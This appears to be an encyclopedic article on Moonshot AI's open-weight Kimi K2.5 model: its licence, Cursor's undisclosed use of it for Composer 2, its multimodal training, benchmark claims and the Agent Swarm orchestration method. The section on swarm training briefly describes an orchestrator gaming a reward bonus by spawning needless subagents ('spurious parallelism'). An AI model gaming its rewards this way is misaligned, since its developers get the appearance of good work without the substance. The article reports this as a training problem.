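# Kimi K2.5: Moonshot AI's open-weight multimodal model and its Agent Swarm

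## What Moonshot released and on what terms

Kimi K2.5 is a large language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 27 January 2026. It accepts text, images and video and answers in text, and anyone may download it and run it on their own hardware. It was the strongest downloadable model at the time. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, in *Kimi K2.5* (2026), ranked only models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google above it. Newer Kimi models have since replaced it. K2.5 also became the base of a widely used American coding product, and the argument over that product put K2.5's licence in the news.

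Moonshot is a start-up founded in 2023 whose backers include Alibaba, Tencent and the venture firm HongShan, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. In *Kimi K2.5*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) traces the model back to Kimi K2, a text-only model released in July 2025 with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a neural network). Willison thought at the time that K2 might be the largest model ever released for download. A September revision doubled the amount of text it could process at once. K2 Thinking, which writes out its reasoning before answering, followed in November. Moonshot said it could make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row without straying from its task. K2.5 added visual input and combined the thinking and non-thinking versions into one model.

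A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are pieces of words or, for K2.5, also patches of images. Developers first pretrain the model by running it over trillions of tokens and adjusting its parameters so that it gets better at predicting text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate example responses, and reinforcement learning rewards it for the outcomes of its own attempts at tasks. These two later stages are called post-training. They prepare the model to work as an agent, which goes through a task in steps and uses tools such as web search or code execution. Moonshot had pretrained K2 on 15 trillion tokens of text. According to the Kimi Team's technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot made K2.5 by attaching a component that encodes images to that pretrained network, continuing pretraining on roughly another 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and visual material,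 and then post-training the result.

K2.5 is a mixture-of-experts model. Its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), lists 61 layers, all but one of which contain 384 sub-networks called experts. In each of these layers, a small router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the 8 with the highest scores, then the layer combines their outputs. One further expert handles every token. The model therefore uses only about 32 billion of its 1.04 trillion parameters, or about 3 per cent, on each token. This saves a great deal of computation but no memory, because the next token may need a different eight experts. The context window, the number of tokens the model can take into account at once, is 256,000, enough for a very long novel.

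Moonshot's launch post on its product site, Kimi, lists four modes: K2.5 Instant, which answers straight away; K2.5 Thinking, which reasons first; K2.5 Agent, which comes with ready-made tools; and K2.5 Agent Swarm, which splits a task among up to 100 subagents. Agent Swarm was in beta, with free credits for subscribers on the higher tiers. Instant and Thinking use the same weights, and a request setting turns the reasoning off.

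Programmers could also use the model through Moonshot's API. DeepLearning.AI's article *Kimi K2.5 Creates Its Own Workforce* gives the launch price as $0.60 per million input tokens, $0.10 per million cached input tokens, and $3.00 per million output tokens. That was cheap compared with closed models, but not with other open ones. Artificial Analysis spent $371 running its whole test suite on K2.5, less than a quarter of the cost for Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 but more than five times the cost for DeepSeek V3.2, another Chinese open-weight model.

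### Open weights, and what stayed closed

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. Moonshot released the weights of the post-trained K2.5 model but little else. The European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), an audit of how much developers disclose, found no weights for the base model (the model after pretraining but before post-training), lists no training data, and notes that the project's code repository contains no code. The technical report describes the stages of training and the number of tokens in each, but not in enough detail for a reader to rebuild the model or identify the texts and images used to train it.

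Moonshot released most of K2.5's weights at 4 bits per parameter, whereas developers commonly use 16 or 8. It used the same method as for K2 Thinking, rounding the weights during training so that the network could adapt. At half a byte each, the model's trillion parameters would take up a little over 500 gigabytes. The download is 595 gigabytes, presumably because some parts of the network keep a higher precision. The original K2 took up about a terabyte.

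Moonshot's launch post calls K2.5 "open-source", and much of the press did the same. Willison had already objected to that description for K2, on the ground that its licence does not meet the standard of the Open Source Initiative, the body that keeps the usual definition of the term. K2.5 has nearly the same licence. Moonshot calls it a "Modified MIT License". The ordinary MIT licence is among the most permissive in software: people may use, change and sell the work for nothing so long as they keep the copyright notice. Moonshot added one condition, which Willison reproduces. It concerns any commercial product or service that uses the model "or any derivative works thereof" and that has either more than 100 million monthly active users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. The company behind such a product must "prominently display 'Kimi K2.5' on the user interface". (The licence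 for K2 has the same thresholds but asks for the words "Kimi K2".)

This is a mild licence condition. Passing either threshold triggers it, but both apply to the product, so a very large company with a small service on K2.5 is exempt. A company whose product passes a threshold only has to display the label. It pays no royalty and does not need permission.

### Running the model at home

Few people can use the permission to run K2.5, because few own a machine that can hold its 595 gigabytes in memory. Willison expected two $10,000 Mac Studios with 512 gigabytes of memory each to be enough. Awni Hannun, a developer of the MLX software for such machines, had used the same setup to run K2 Thinking, which is almost exactly the same size, at 15 tokens a second. In March 2026 hobbyists ran K2.5 itself with much less memory by leaving the experts on the computer's solid-state drive and fetching only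 the ones each token needed, which the mixture-of-experts design makes possible. Willison records one such run on an Apple machine with 128 gigabytes of memory, at about 1.7 tokens a second, which is slower than most people read.

*Kimi K2.5 Creates Its Own Workforce* reports a speed of 109.5 tokens a second for the hosted model. Its advantage in cost is even larger. Two Mac Studios running nonstop at 15 tokens a second would generate about 470 million tokens in a year, which Moonshot's API sold at launch for about $1,400. At that rate, the $20,000 of hardware would take fourteen years to pay for itself. This estimate excludes electricity and the price of input tokens, which can be considerable in agent work, but neither comes close to making up the difference for someone who uses the model a few hours a day. The API is cheaper because a data centre serves many people at once. Each time it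 reads an expert's weights from memory, it can apply them to tokens from many requests, whereas a private owner pays for hardware to hold all trillion parameters and keeps most of them idle.

People who cannot send their data to an outside company may still find the hardware worth buying. For others, the open weights mainly provide a choice of host, since any cloud company may offer K2.5 alongside Moonshot. The hosted versions are not quite interchangeable. Moonshot warned that only its own API initially supported video in chat, and it directed users of other hosts to the Kimi Vendor Verifier, a tool for checking that a deployment is correct.

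### Cursor's Composer 2

Open weights also allow a company to continue training the model. Anysphere, the American maker of the code editor Cursor, did this on a large scale. In March 2026 it launched Composer 2, a coding model for use inside the editor. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2* (2026) described the model as "frontier-level" and attributed the improvement to "our first continued pretraining run". It did not say which model the run started from.

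According to VentureBeat, a developer who goes by Fynn found out within hours. Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a local proxy server and read the model's name in an outgoing request, "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". The first part refers to K2.5, and "rl" stands for reinforcement learning. Cursor soon closed the gap that had allowed the interception. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Kimi employees with the discovery, and both may have happened.

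Cursor did not dispute the finding. Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, wrote in a post reproduced by Dataconomy (2026) that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base, and that the company was following the licence. Co-founder Aman Sanger conceded that it "was a miss to not mention the Kimi base" and promised to do better with the next model. Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said, in a statement that Willison (2026) preserves in full, that Cursor used K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". Moonshot's staff had apparently been less friendly earlier. *Cursor dodged the huge bullet about Kimi K2.5*, a post on deepakness's personal blog, reports that several of them had posted that Cursor never came to them for a licence, and that those posts then disappeared.

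Robinson's point about compute has some merit. Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a long process of additional training: further pretraining on mostly code, a short round of supervised fine-tuning, and then reinforcement learning that updated all of the model's parameters, using programming tasks in close imitations of real Cursor sessions. Fireworks ran the copies of the model that attempted these tasks during training. The results on three programming tests were as follows.

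| Test | K2.5, as Cursor measured it | K2.5, as Moonshot reported it | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | none | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

The gain is very uneven. It is largest on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' sessions and which most resembles the training. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public set of real software bugs, Composer 2 beats Moonshot's own figure for K2.5 by less than a point. Cursor had specialized a model that could already program well. Compute is also an odd measure of who deserves credit. Before training, Cursor compared K2.5 with at least two other Chinese models, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5, on criteria including coding knowledge and the ability to keep track of a file through many edits. This suggests that Cursor thought the choice of starting model mattered.

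Whether Cursor broke the licence is harder to settle. Composer 2 is clearly a derivative of K2.5, and Cursor's revenue was almost certainly above the threshold. Cursor brought in $608 million between 14 August 2026, when SpaceX completed its purchase of Anysphere, and the end of September, or around $380 million a month, according to *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The figure for March was no doubt lower, but it would have to be nineteen times lower for the clause not to apply. The public licence would therefore have required Cursor to display "Kimi K2.5" in the editor's interface, and a mention in a blog post would not have been enough.

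But a copyright owner can also grant rights on other terms by private contract, and both companies pointed to the arrangement with Fireworks. Cursor complied from the start if that contract waived the label requirement, but if it merely passed on the public licence, Cursor was in breach and Moonshot chose not to enforce it. Neither company's statement gives the contract's terms, and the other public evidence doesn't settle the question. VentureBeat writes both that the use was commercially licensed and that Cursor may not at first have met the attribution requirement. The deleted posts are inconclusive because employees may not have known what Fireworks had agreed.

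The case does expose a weakness in this kind of clause. Anyone can download the weights, so Moonshot has no list of users, and further training can change a model's behaviour enough that outsiders may not recognise it. Fynn identified the model because Cursor had left the original name in an identifier and had not blocked interception, although it had done so for the previous Composer. A more careful company could have hidden the model's origin for longer, perhaps permanently.

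Within days, Cursor changed its practice and named K2.5 as the base model in its technical report, and Rush thanked the team behind K2.5 in *A technical report on Composer 2*. The next version, Composer 2.5, starts from the same Kimi checkpoint, according to its announcement. According to Cursor's *Composer* page, the company's own share of the compute is 85 per cent, and it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceX's AI division, which would end the dependence on Moonshot. Moonshot meanwhile tightened its terms. Willison reports that its licence for Kimi K3, from July 2026, requires companies that sell access to models and take in more than $20 million over twelve months to sign a separate agreement before any commercial use.

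## How the model was trained on text, images and video

Developers usually finish a text-only model like Kimi K2 first, then attach a network that encodes images and train the two together for a while. The alternative is to mix images into the training data from the start, which produces what researchers call a "native" model. *More Than Seeing* (2026) defines the term strictly, requiring a single model to train from scratch on text interleaved with images.

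The Kimi Team trained K2.5 from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the network) near the end of K2's pretraining, which had used no images. K2.5 is therefore not a native multimodal model in the strict sense, which requires vision from the very beginning of training. Moonshot nonetheless calls it one, and *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (Han, Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) lists it among models that integrate vision from the start. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) uses the more modest term "midtraining" for adding images to a model pretrained on text.

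The label is partly justified. Moonshot's second round of pretraining was about as long as the first, and it mixed text and visual tokens throughout at a constant, undisclosed ratio. The data therefore included images for roughly half of K2.5's pretraining, measured in tokens. K2.5 is native in the sense that it learned from images on a very large scale during pretraining, but it was already a competent text model before images were introduced.

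### The vision encoder

A separate network, MoonViT-3D, processes images before they reach the language model. It cuts each image into small patches and computes a list of numbers for each patch. A small network called the projector then converts these lists into a form the language model can process alongside text tokens. MoonViT-3D takes each image at its original resolution, whereas many encoders shrink every image to a fixed size or cut large ones into tiles. It lays the patches end to end in one sequence, so a larger image makes a longer sequence.

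The encoder processes video in groups of up to four consecutive frames. It puts the patches from each group into one sequence, which lets it relate patches across frames and detect movement. It then averages the frames patch by patch, so a group takes up no more space than a single frame and the same context window can fit a video four times as long. The encoder uses the same weights for still images and video, so it can apply what it learned from images to video.

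In its tests on long videos, Moonshot used 2,048 evenly spaced frames. These make 512 groups of four, which leaves at most 500 tokens per group in a 256,000-token context window. In a two-hour film, the frames would be 3.5 seconds apart, so a one-second event could easily fall between them.

Moonshot started the encoder from SigLIP, an existing image network, and first trained it to produce captions together with Moonlight, a language model with 16 billion parameters. This stage used about a trillion tokens but little computation, because Moonlight is so small. Moonshot then very briefly trained only the projector, to connect the encoder to the full-size model. Joint pretraining came next, followed by a stage with better data and longer inputs. Besides captioned pictures, the visual data included scanned documents, videos, screenshots with records of what a user clicked, and web pages paired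 with the code that produces them. The web page data is directly relevant to a use that Moonshot advertised at launch, rebuilding a website from a picture or a screen recording.

### When to add the images

Moonshot's case for mixing in images early rests on an experiment with three training runs. All three used the same numbers of text and visual tokens, with visual tokens making up a tenth of the total. The first run spread the visual tokens evenly from the start. The second used only text for the first half of training, then a mix with 20 per cent visual tokens. The third used only text for the first 80 per cent of training, then a mix with 50 per cent visual tokens. The scores were as follows.

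| Images introduced | Vision knowledge | Vision reasoning | Reading text in images | Text knowledge | Text reasoning | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 25.8 | 43.8 | 65.7 | 45.5 | 58.5 | 24.8 |
| Halfway | 25.0 | 40.7 | 64.1 | 43.9 | 58.6 | 24.0 |
| At 80 per cent | 24.2 | 39.0 | 61.5 | 43.1 | 57.8 | 24.0 |

The early run is ahead in five of the six columns, mostly by very little. The spread is 1.6 points in vision knowledge and 0.8 in both text reasoning and code. It exceeds four points only in vision reasoning and in reading text in images. Moonshot doesn't report the model's size or any repeated runs, so it is hard to tell how much of a one-point gap is chance.

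The experiment also supports K2.5's recipe less directly than Moonshot implies. K2.5's timing most resembles that of the run that introduced images halfway. The Kimi Team observed that text scores in both runs that added images later dropped when the images were introduced, then gradually recovered. K2.5's text scores presumably followed a similar pattern.

Moonshot calls the early schedule "early fusion", but *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor et al., 2025) uses the term for the design of the network, not for timing. The paper classifies models with a separate vision encoder as "late fusion", which would include K2.5.

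Outside research partly supports Moonshot's finding on when to introduce images during training. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (Liew, Suzuki and Tokui, 2026) compared schedules on a fixed budget of 56 billion tokens, using models of 300 million and 1 billion parameters. Introducing images early harmed text performance the least. Introducing them late made the models better at predicting captions, but the advantage shrank in the larger model and brought no consistent improvement on vision benchmarks. Moonshot, by contrast, found early introduction better on all three of its vision measures. The larger model in the study was about a thousandth the size of K2.5, so the results may not apply to K2.5.

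*Should VLMs be Pre-trained with Image Data?* (2025) tested a choice closer to the one Moonshot faced. A 1-billion-parameter model that received images 80 per cent of the way through pretraining did 2 per cent better, on average over six tasks, than one that received them after pretraining had finished. This gives some support for starting from a checkpoint before the end of K2's training instead of from the finished model.

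Moonshot goes further in its Kimi launch post, writing that at scale "the trade-off between vision and text capabilities disappears". It has published no comparison across scales that would show this. In Liew and colleagues' experiments, introducing images late harmed text performance about as much in the larger model as in the small one.

### Teaching visual tool use with text

A newly pretrained model that accepts images does not normally use tools on them. This is a problem for reinforcement learning, which can only reward things the model at least sometimes tries. Developers usually solve it by preparing worked examples with images, but according to the Kimi Team these tend to cover only simple diagrams and a few operations such as cropping and rotating. Moonshot instead used only text in supervised fine-tuning, with every image operation written as Python code, a method it calls zero-vision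 SFT. This was enough to get the model to measure, count and locate things in real pictures, probably because joint pretraining had already taught it to connect images and text.

In one of Moonshot's examples of the behaviour it wanted, a user gives the finished model a pie chart without figures and asks what percentage is green and blue. K2.5 writes a program that sorts the pixels by colour and counts 26,994 red, 13,752 blue and 18,032 green ones. These add up to less than the total number of coloured pixels, which K2.5 attributes to borders and blurred edges, so it divides by the sum of the three counts instead and answers 54.1 per cent. In another example, K2.5 solves a maze by estimating the two end points from the image and finding the route with a standard search algorithm. It mistakes the ant, which the user wanted to help through the maze, for the finish rather than the start, but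 the path is the same in either direction.

Moonshot reports that fine-tuning on text and images together gave "much worse performance" on visual agent tasks. It calls these experiments preliminary and publishes no figures. It suggests that a shortage of good visual examples may have been the cause. If so, a developer with better examples might get the opposite result.

There is firmer evidence that skills can transfer from text to images. In *Magistral* (2025), the French company Mistral used reinforcement learning on text alone to train models that already accepted images, and their scores on image tests rose, in one case by 12 points. A small pilot in *MidTool* (2026), which K2.5 inspired, was less encouraging. The pilot gave a 4-billion-parameter model extra training on text-only tool use and then tested it on visual tasks. The share of tool calls that worked rose from 59 to 72 per cent,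 but the average answer score rose only from 0.057 to 0.066 out of 1. The model often called a tool successfully and then failed to use the result.

### Reinforcement learning on images

After zero-vision SFT, K2.5 sometimes ignored the picture. To fix this, Moonshot used reinforcement learning on tasks that require looking at an image: finding and counting objects, reading charts and documents, and solving science problems selected because the text alone is not enough. The model gets partial credit based on how close its count is to the true number, or how much the box it draws around an object overlaps the correct box. Moonshot also fine-tuned the model further on successful attempts. It then ran joint reinforcement learning, grouping tasks by the ability they require, such as reasoning or coding, and mixing text and image problems within each group.

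The Kimi Team found that the model did better on text tests after the visual stage than before it. Its score rose from 84.7 to 86.4 on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam; from 84.3 to 86.4 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions; and from 56.7 to 58.9 on LongBench v2, which tests the understanding of long documents. Their explanation is that practice in extracting structured information from images made the model more certain on similar text questions.

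These figures are decent evidence that visual training did not harm the abilities tested. They are much weaker evidence that the images caused the improvement, because Moonshot reports no control run with an equal amount of extra reinforcement learning on text. Reinforcement learning of either kind gives a model practice in reasoning and settling on an answer, which could explain the gains. The gains are also modest. The 2.1-point gain on GPQA-Diamond amounts to about four of its 198 questions.

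Other researchers have run a related control, and the results justify the worry. In *SeePhys Pro* (2026), models' scores on several benchmarks rose even when they went through reinforcement learning on visual physics problems with the images removed. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) calls these "blind gains". They are not inevitable. On tasks designed so that only the picture gives the answer, a model trained without images recovered essentially none of the improvement in finding the right object. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that such training reliably affects the middle and later layers of the network, where it improves reasoning about what the model sees more than perception itself. If the same holds for K2.5, it would be unsurprising for visual training to help with text too.

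Direct tests of whether training on images improves performance on text have had mixed results. In *Long Grounded Thoughts* (2025), fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on visual problems raised its MMLU-Pro score by about 4 points. *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on images raised scores on general knowledge tests, including MMLU-Pro, but lowered them on two text-based mathematics tests. Moonshot's before-and-after comparison has no mathematics test, so it would have missed such a loss.

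### Toggle and the length of answers

Moonshot also developed a reinforcement learning method called Toggle to shorten the model's reasoning. Reasoning models tend to do better when they write more, but each token adds time and expense. Training under a fixed length limit makes answers shorter, but the Kimi Team found that models trained this way still cut their reasoning short when later given harder problems and allowed more tokens.

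Toggle therefore alternates between two phases, switching after a set number of training iterations. In the limited phase, a correct answer earns its reward only if it stays within a length limit. Moonshot sets this limit for each problem from the lengths of the model's correct answers at the start of training, and applies it only to problems the model already solves often enough. In the unlimited phase, the model may write up to the maximum length and earns the usual reward.

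In a test on K2 Thinking, Toggle cut output by 25 to 30 per cent with little loss of accuracy. When Moonshot applied it only to mathematics and programming, answers to general knowledge and science questions became shorter too. Moonshot reports no such test for K2.5, but the model writes less than K2 Thinking on most benchmarks, though slightly more on GPQA-Diamond. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, it used 25,000 tokens per problem, against 30,000 for K2 Thinking. Artificial Analysis counted about 82 million reasoning tokens for K2.5 over its test suite and 95 million for K2 Thinking. Too much else changed between the two models to attribute the difference to Toggle. K2.5 was still wordy by the standards of the time, as Gemini 3 Pro used only 15,000 tokens per problem on AIME.

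### Results on image and video tests

Moonshot compared K2.5 with the leading closed models of January 2026 on vision benchmarks. MMMU-Pro contains questions with images from many academic subjects, and OCRBench tests how well a model reads text in images. BabyVision tests basic visual reasoning that depends little on language, LVBench tests understanding of long videos, and ZeroBench is a set of 100 extremely hard visual questions.

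| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 78.5 | 81.0 | 79.5 | 74.0 |
| OCRBench | 92.3 | 90.3 | 80.7 | 86.5 |
| BabyVision | 36.5 | 49.7 | 34.4 | 14.2 |
| LVBench | 75.9 | 73.5 | none | 57.3 |
| ZeroBench | 9 | 8 | 9 | 3 |
| ZeroBench with tools | 11 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

The Kimi Team's own ZeroBench scores contradict its description of the results as "substantially ahead of competing models". Without tools, K2.5 ties with GPT-5.2 and beats Gemini 3 Pro by one question. With tools, it loses to Gemini by one question.

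Of the 21 image and video results that Moonshot published, K2.5 led outright in nine, as did Gemini 3 Pro. Four of K2.5's leads were 0.3 points or less. It did best at reading documents and following long videos, and was far behind Gemini on BabyVision. K2.5 beat Qwen3-VL-235B, the open-weight vision model that Moonshot chose as a baseline, on every image and video test for which both have a score.

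Moonshot ran many of the closed models' tests itself, and some of the scores may be too low. GPT-5.2 returned nothing for about 10 per cent of the vision questions even after three retries, and Moonshot counted these as wrong. It acknowledges that the scores probably understate the model's ability. If GPT-5.2 failed to answer a tenth of the OCRBench questions and would have done as well on them as on the rest, its score would rise from 80.7 to about 90, close to K2.5's. Gemini 3 Pro's result on InfoVQA, a test on infographics, is even stranger. Moonshot reports a score of 57.2, compared with 92.6 for K2.5 and 89.5 for Qwen3-VL. A fault in the test run seems more likely than such a weakness in Gemini.

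The only independent check is on MMMU-Pro, where Artificial Analysis measured 75 per cent for K2.5 and Moonshot reported 78.5. Artificial Analysis placed the model slightly behind Gemini 3 Pro and level with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, whereas Moonshot had it 4.5 points ahead of Claude. Differences in prompts and settings can easily produce a gap of this size. K2.5 scored in the same range as the closed models in both sets of results. No leading open-weight model had done this before, because K2.5 was the first of them to accept images.

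Zero-vision SFT and the reinforcement learning after it taught K2.5 to work on images with code, but figures Moonshot published later show that this skill helped K2.5 little on two benchmarks and helped later models more. In the model card of K2.5's successor, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6*, access to Python raises K2.5's score from 36.5 to 40.5 on BabyVision but lowers it from 78.5 to 77.7 on MMMU-Pro. K2.6 scores 39.8 on BabyVision without Python and 68.5 with it. By July 2026, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the next model scored 85.7 on BabyVision with similar help.

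## How Agent Swarm divides a task among parallel agents

K2.5 normally works as a single agent, taking one step at a time. On a large job, such as looking up the same facts for a hundred companies, every lookup adds to the waiting time, and the results pile up until they no longer fit in the context window. In Agent Swarm mode, K2.5 acts as an orchestrator. It divides the job into parts, creates subagents to work on them at the same time, and combines what they find.

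Agent Swarm's orchestrator decides during a task which subagents to create, what each one does and in what order they work, so their number and roles vary from one task to the next. In earlier multi-agent systems, a person usually made these choices beforehand and built them into a fixed workflow. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm* traces the idea for the swarm to an employee who wanted Kimi to gather stock market news every day. She wrote the workflow in Python as a series of if-else rules, and stopped at line one hundred when she realised that she was coding a multi-agent system by hand.

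Context management also lets a single agent keep going after its context window fills up. Under the "discard-all" method, the software deletes the agent's whole history once it passes a set length. A milder method, "hide-tool-result", keeps the agent's reasoning and only the latest round of tool results. Either way, the agent loses information it may need later and still has to do everything in sequence. A swarm keeps most of the detail out of the main context because each subagent has its own context window and passes on only its results.

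### A run from start to finish

The orchestrator has the usual search, browsing and coding tools, plus two for managing subagents. It uses `create_subagent` to give a subagent a name and a system prompt that defines its role. It uses `assign_task` to send a named subagent a description of the work, and it can send many assignments at once. Each subagent makes its own tool calls and returns a single message. It has no access to the orchestrator's history or the other subagents' work, so the assignment has to contain all the information it needs.

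The Kimi Team demonstrated this on a complete playthrough of the video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, recorded in 32 videos that total 24 hours and 40 gigabytes. The user asked for a web page with a timeline of events and the moments when the player leveled up. A single agent would have struggled to see enough of the material, because the 2,048 frames that Moonshot used in its long-video tests would be 42 seconds apart if spread over 24 hours.

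The orchestrator first listed the files, then created 32 subagents and assigned one video to each. The subagent assigned the prologue extracted 82 frames, examined them and saved its analysis to a file. After reading the analyses, the orchestrator picked out highlights such as boss fights and created nine more subagents to cut clips of them. In the one clip assignment that the Kimi Team reproduces, the orchestrator wrote out the full command for the video software, so the subagent mostly just had to run it. Finally, the orchestrator built the page.

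K2.5 was partly following instructions when it divided the task this way. Its reasoning refers to a file, AGENTS.md, with standing instructions to use parallel subagents for videos of 25 megabytes or more. The Kimi Team doesn't report how accurate the timeline was.

### How Moonshot trained the orchestrator

Moonshot's training method, Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL), trains only the orchestrator. The subagents are frozen at checkpoints from earlier in training.

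Moonshot keeps the subagents frozen during training because a final answer gives little information about which agents did well. If a swarm of fifty subagents gets a question wrong, the orchestrator may have divided the task badly, or one subagent may have misread a web page. The swarm can also answer correctly despite several bad reports. Rewarding every agent for the final answer would therefore reinforce some mistakes and discourage some good work. With frozen subagents, the orchestrator can treat a report much like a search result returned by its environment, and it doesn't have to adapt to subagents that keep changing. To save computation, Moonshot started with small models as subagents and switched to larger ones later.

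The reward for each attempt has three parts:

r = λ1 · r_parallel + λ2 · r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, measures how well the swarm solved the task. Used alone, it can lead to what Moonshot calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator does all the work itself. This happens easily, presumably because an orchestrator that delegates badly at first scores better when it doesn't delegate, so it never learns to delegate well. The term r_parallel counteracts this by rewarding the creation of subagents.

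That bonus can cause a different problem, spurious parallelism, in which the orchestrator creates many subagents just to collect the reward, without dividing the task sensibly. Moonshot therefore added r_finish, which rewards the share of subtasks that the subagents complete. This only partly fixes the problem, because the orchestrator could still assign trivial subtasks that are certain to be finished.

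The weights λ1 and λ2 fall to zero over the course of training, so by the end the orchestrator is no longer rewarded for such tricks or for splitting a task that one agent would do better. By then it should have had enough practice at delegating to do so when it helps.

Moonshot also wrote training tasks that a single agent could hardly finish within its step limit, including broad searches, questions with several lines of reasoning, long documents and mass downloads. The prompts did not tell the model to work in parallel. Accuracy and the average amount of parallel work both rose during training. Moonshot has not published the exact formulas for the two bonuses, the weights given to them or the schedule for reducing those weights, so other developers would find the experiment hard to repeat. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*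 (2026) makes the same point.

### Critical steps

During training, Moonshot limited the number of critical steps in an attempt, not the total number of steps. Critical steps are those on the longest chain that must run one after another:

CriticalSteps = Σ_t (S_main(t) + max_i S_sub,i(t))

Here t is the stage number. S_main(t) is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage t, usually one, and S_sub,i(t) is the number subagent i takes. Only the slowest subagent in each stage counts, because the orchestrator waits for all the subagents to finish.

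Suppose a task requires 100 lookups, which take 12 steps on average and 20 at most. A single agent needs 1,200 steps. A swarm might spend one step planning, one dispatching 100 subagents and one merging their results. The planning stage counts as 1 critical step, the dispatching stage as 1 + 20 and the merging stage as 1, for a total of 23. The swarm's total work is 1,203 steps, slightly more than the single agent's.

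Dividing the work evenly lowers the number of critical steps. If the orchestrator created only ten subagents with ten lookups each, the slowest would take at least 120 steps and the run at least 123. But the measure doesn't count some wasted work. Another hundred subagents repeating the same lookups would double the computation without adding any critical steps, as long as none took more than 20 steps.

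Critical steps don't measure elapsed time either. *From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same measure and cautions that it leaves out differences in tool speed, communication overhead and competition for resources. For example, a hundred subagents that all query the same slow website will take longer than one subagent would.

### Moonshot's results

Moonshot tested the swarm on three benchmarks. BrowseComp consists of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. WideSearch requires a table of facts about many items, which is scored cell by cell using item F1, a measure that penalises both wrong and missing entries. The third, an unpublished Moonshot test, covers open-ended web research, mass downloads, reading more than 100 documents and writing texts of more than 100,000 words.

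| Test | K2.5, single agent | K2.5 Agent Swarm | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 | 37.0 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | 79.0 | 76.2 |
| Moonshot's own test | 41.6 | 58.3 | 45.8 |

The 17.8-point gain on BrowseComp overstates what parallel work contributes. The single agent had no context management in that run, and Moonshot counted every task that outgrew the context window as a failure. With discard-all, a much simpler method than a swarm for staying within the window, the same single agent scores 74.9. The swarm scores 3.5 points higher than that, in what appears to be one run of each. Most of the 17.8 points therefore come from staying within the context window.

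The same problem affects WideSearch, where the single agent had no context management. Moonshot published no single-agent score with it, so it is unclear how much of the 6.3-point gain would remain if the single agent had it. The gain on Moonshot's own test is large, but Moonshot designed those tasks to reward parallel work.

Other developers soon reached similar BrowseComp scores without a swarm. Two weeks after the release, Maxime Labonne pointed out in *Kimi K2.5: Still Worth It After Two Weeks?* that the open-weight model Qwen3.5 had a reported score of 78.6 using a single agent with discard-all. The much smaller MiniMax M2.5 had a reported score of 76.3.

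Speed is the stronger argument for the swarm. On WideSearch, the Kimi Team compared how long each system took to reach a given score. The swarm was 3 times as fast as the single agent for a target of 30 per cent, and 4.5 times as fast for 70 per cent. Between those targets, the single agent's time roughly quadrupled, while the swarm's increased by a factor of about 2.7. The advertised 4.5-fold speedup is therefore the best case, on a test well suited to parallel work. It may also not be a direct measurement of time. The technical report labels the result "execution time", but the Kimi launch post describes it as a reduction in critical steps that translates into a similar saving in time.

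Moonshot did not publish the total compute used in any of these runs. It could be high, because each subagent could take up to 100 steps on BrowseComp, though the orchestrator could take only 15. But a single agent late in a long task has to process a much longer history at every step than a subagent does, so a swarm that takes more steps could still use less compute than its step count suggests. Without token counts, a user cannot know whether the faster answer takes slightly more compute or several times as much.

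### Independent tests

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), the most direct outside test of K2.5 as an orchestrator, had ten models direct a swarm on eight kinds of task, with 50 examples of each. K2.5 came ninth, with an average score of 32.8, against 50.5 for GPT-5.4 in first place. It ranked second on two tasks, finding the causes of software failures and exploring an unknown map for treasure. On wide search it scored 12.1, while most of the others scored around 30 or more. It scored only 36.5 on downloading batches of files, a type of task Moonshot had included in its training.

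Gao and colleagues found that K2.5 ran more subagents at once than any other model they studied, but Gemini 3 Flash saved more time with a moderate number. They conclude that how a task is divided matters more than the number of subagents. They also found that the models were generally worse at combining results than at dividing and assigning tasks.

These scores do not contradict Moonshot's, because the conditions were very different. The orchestrator could not use tools itself, could see only part of the task, and had to choose its subagents from a pool of other companies' models, whereas K2.5 had trained with Kimi subagents and its own tools. In the new setting, K2.5 still ran subagents in parallel but lost much of the benefit, which suggests that its skill at orchestration depends heavily on the setting in which it learned.

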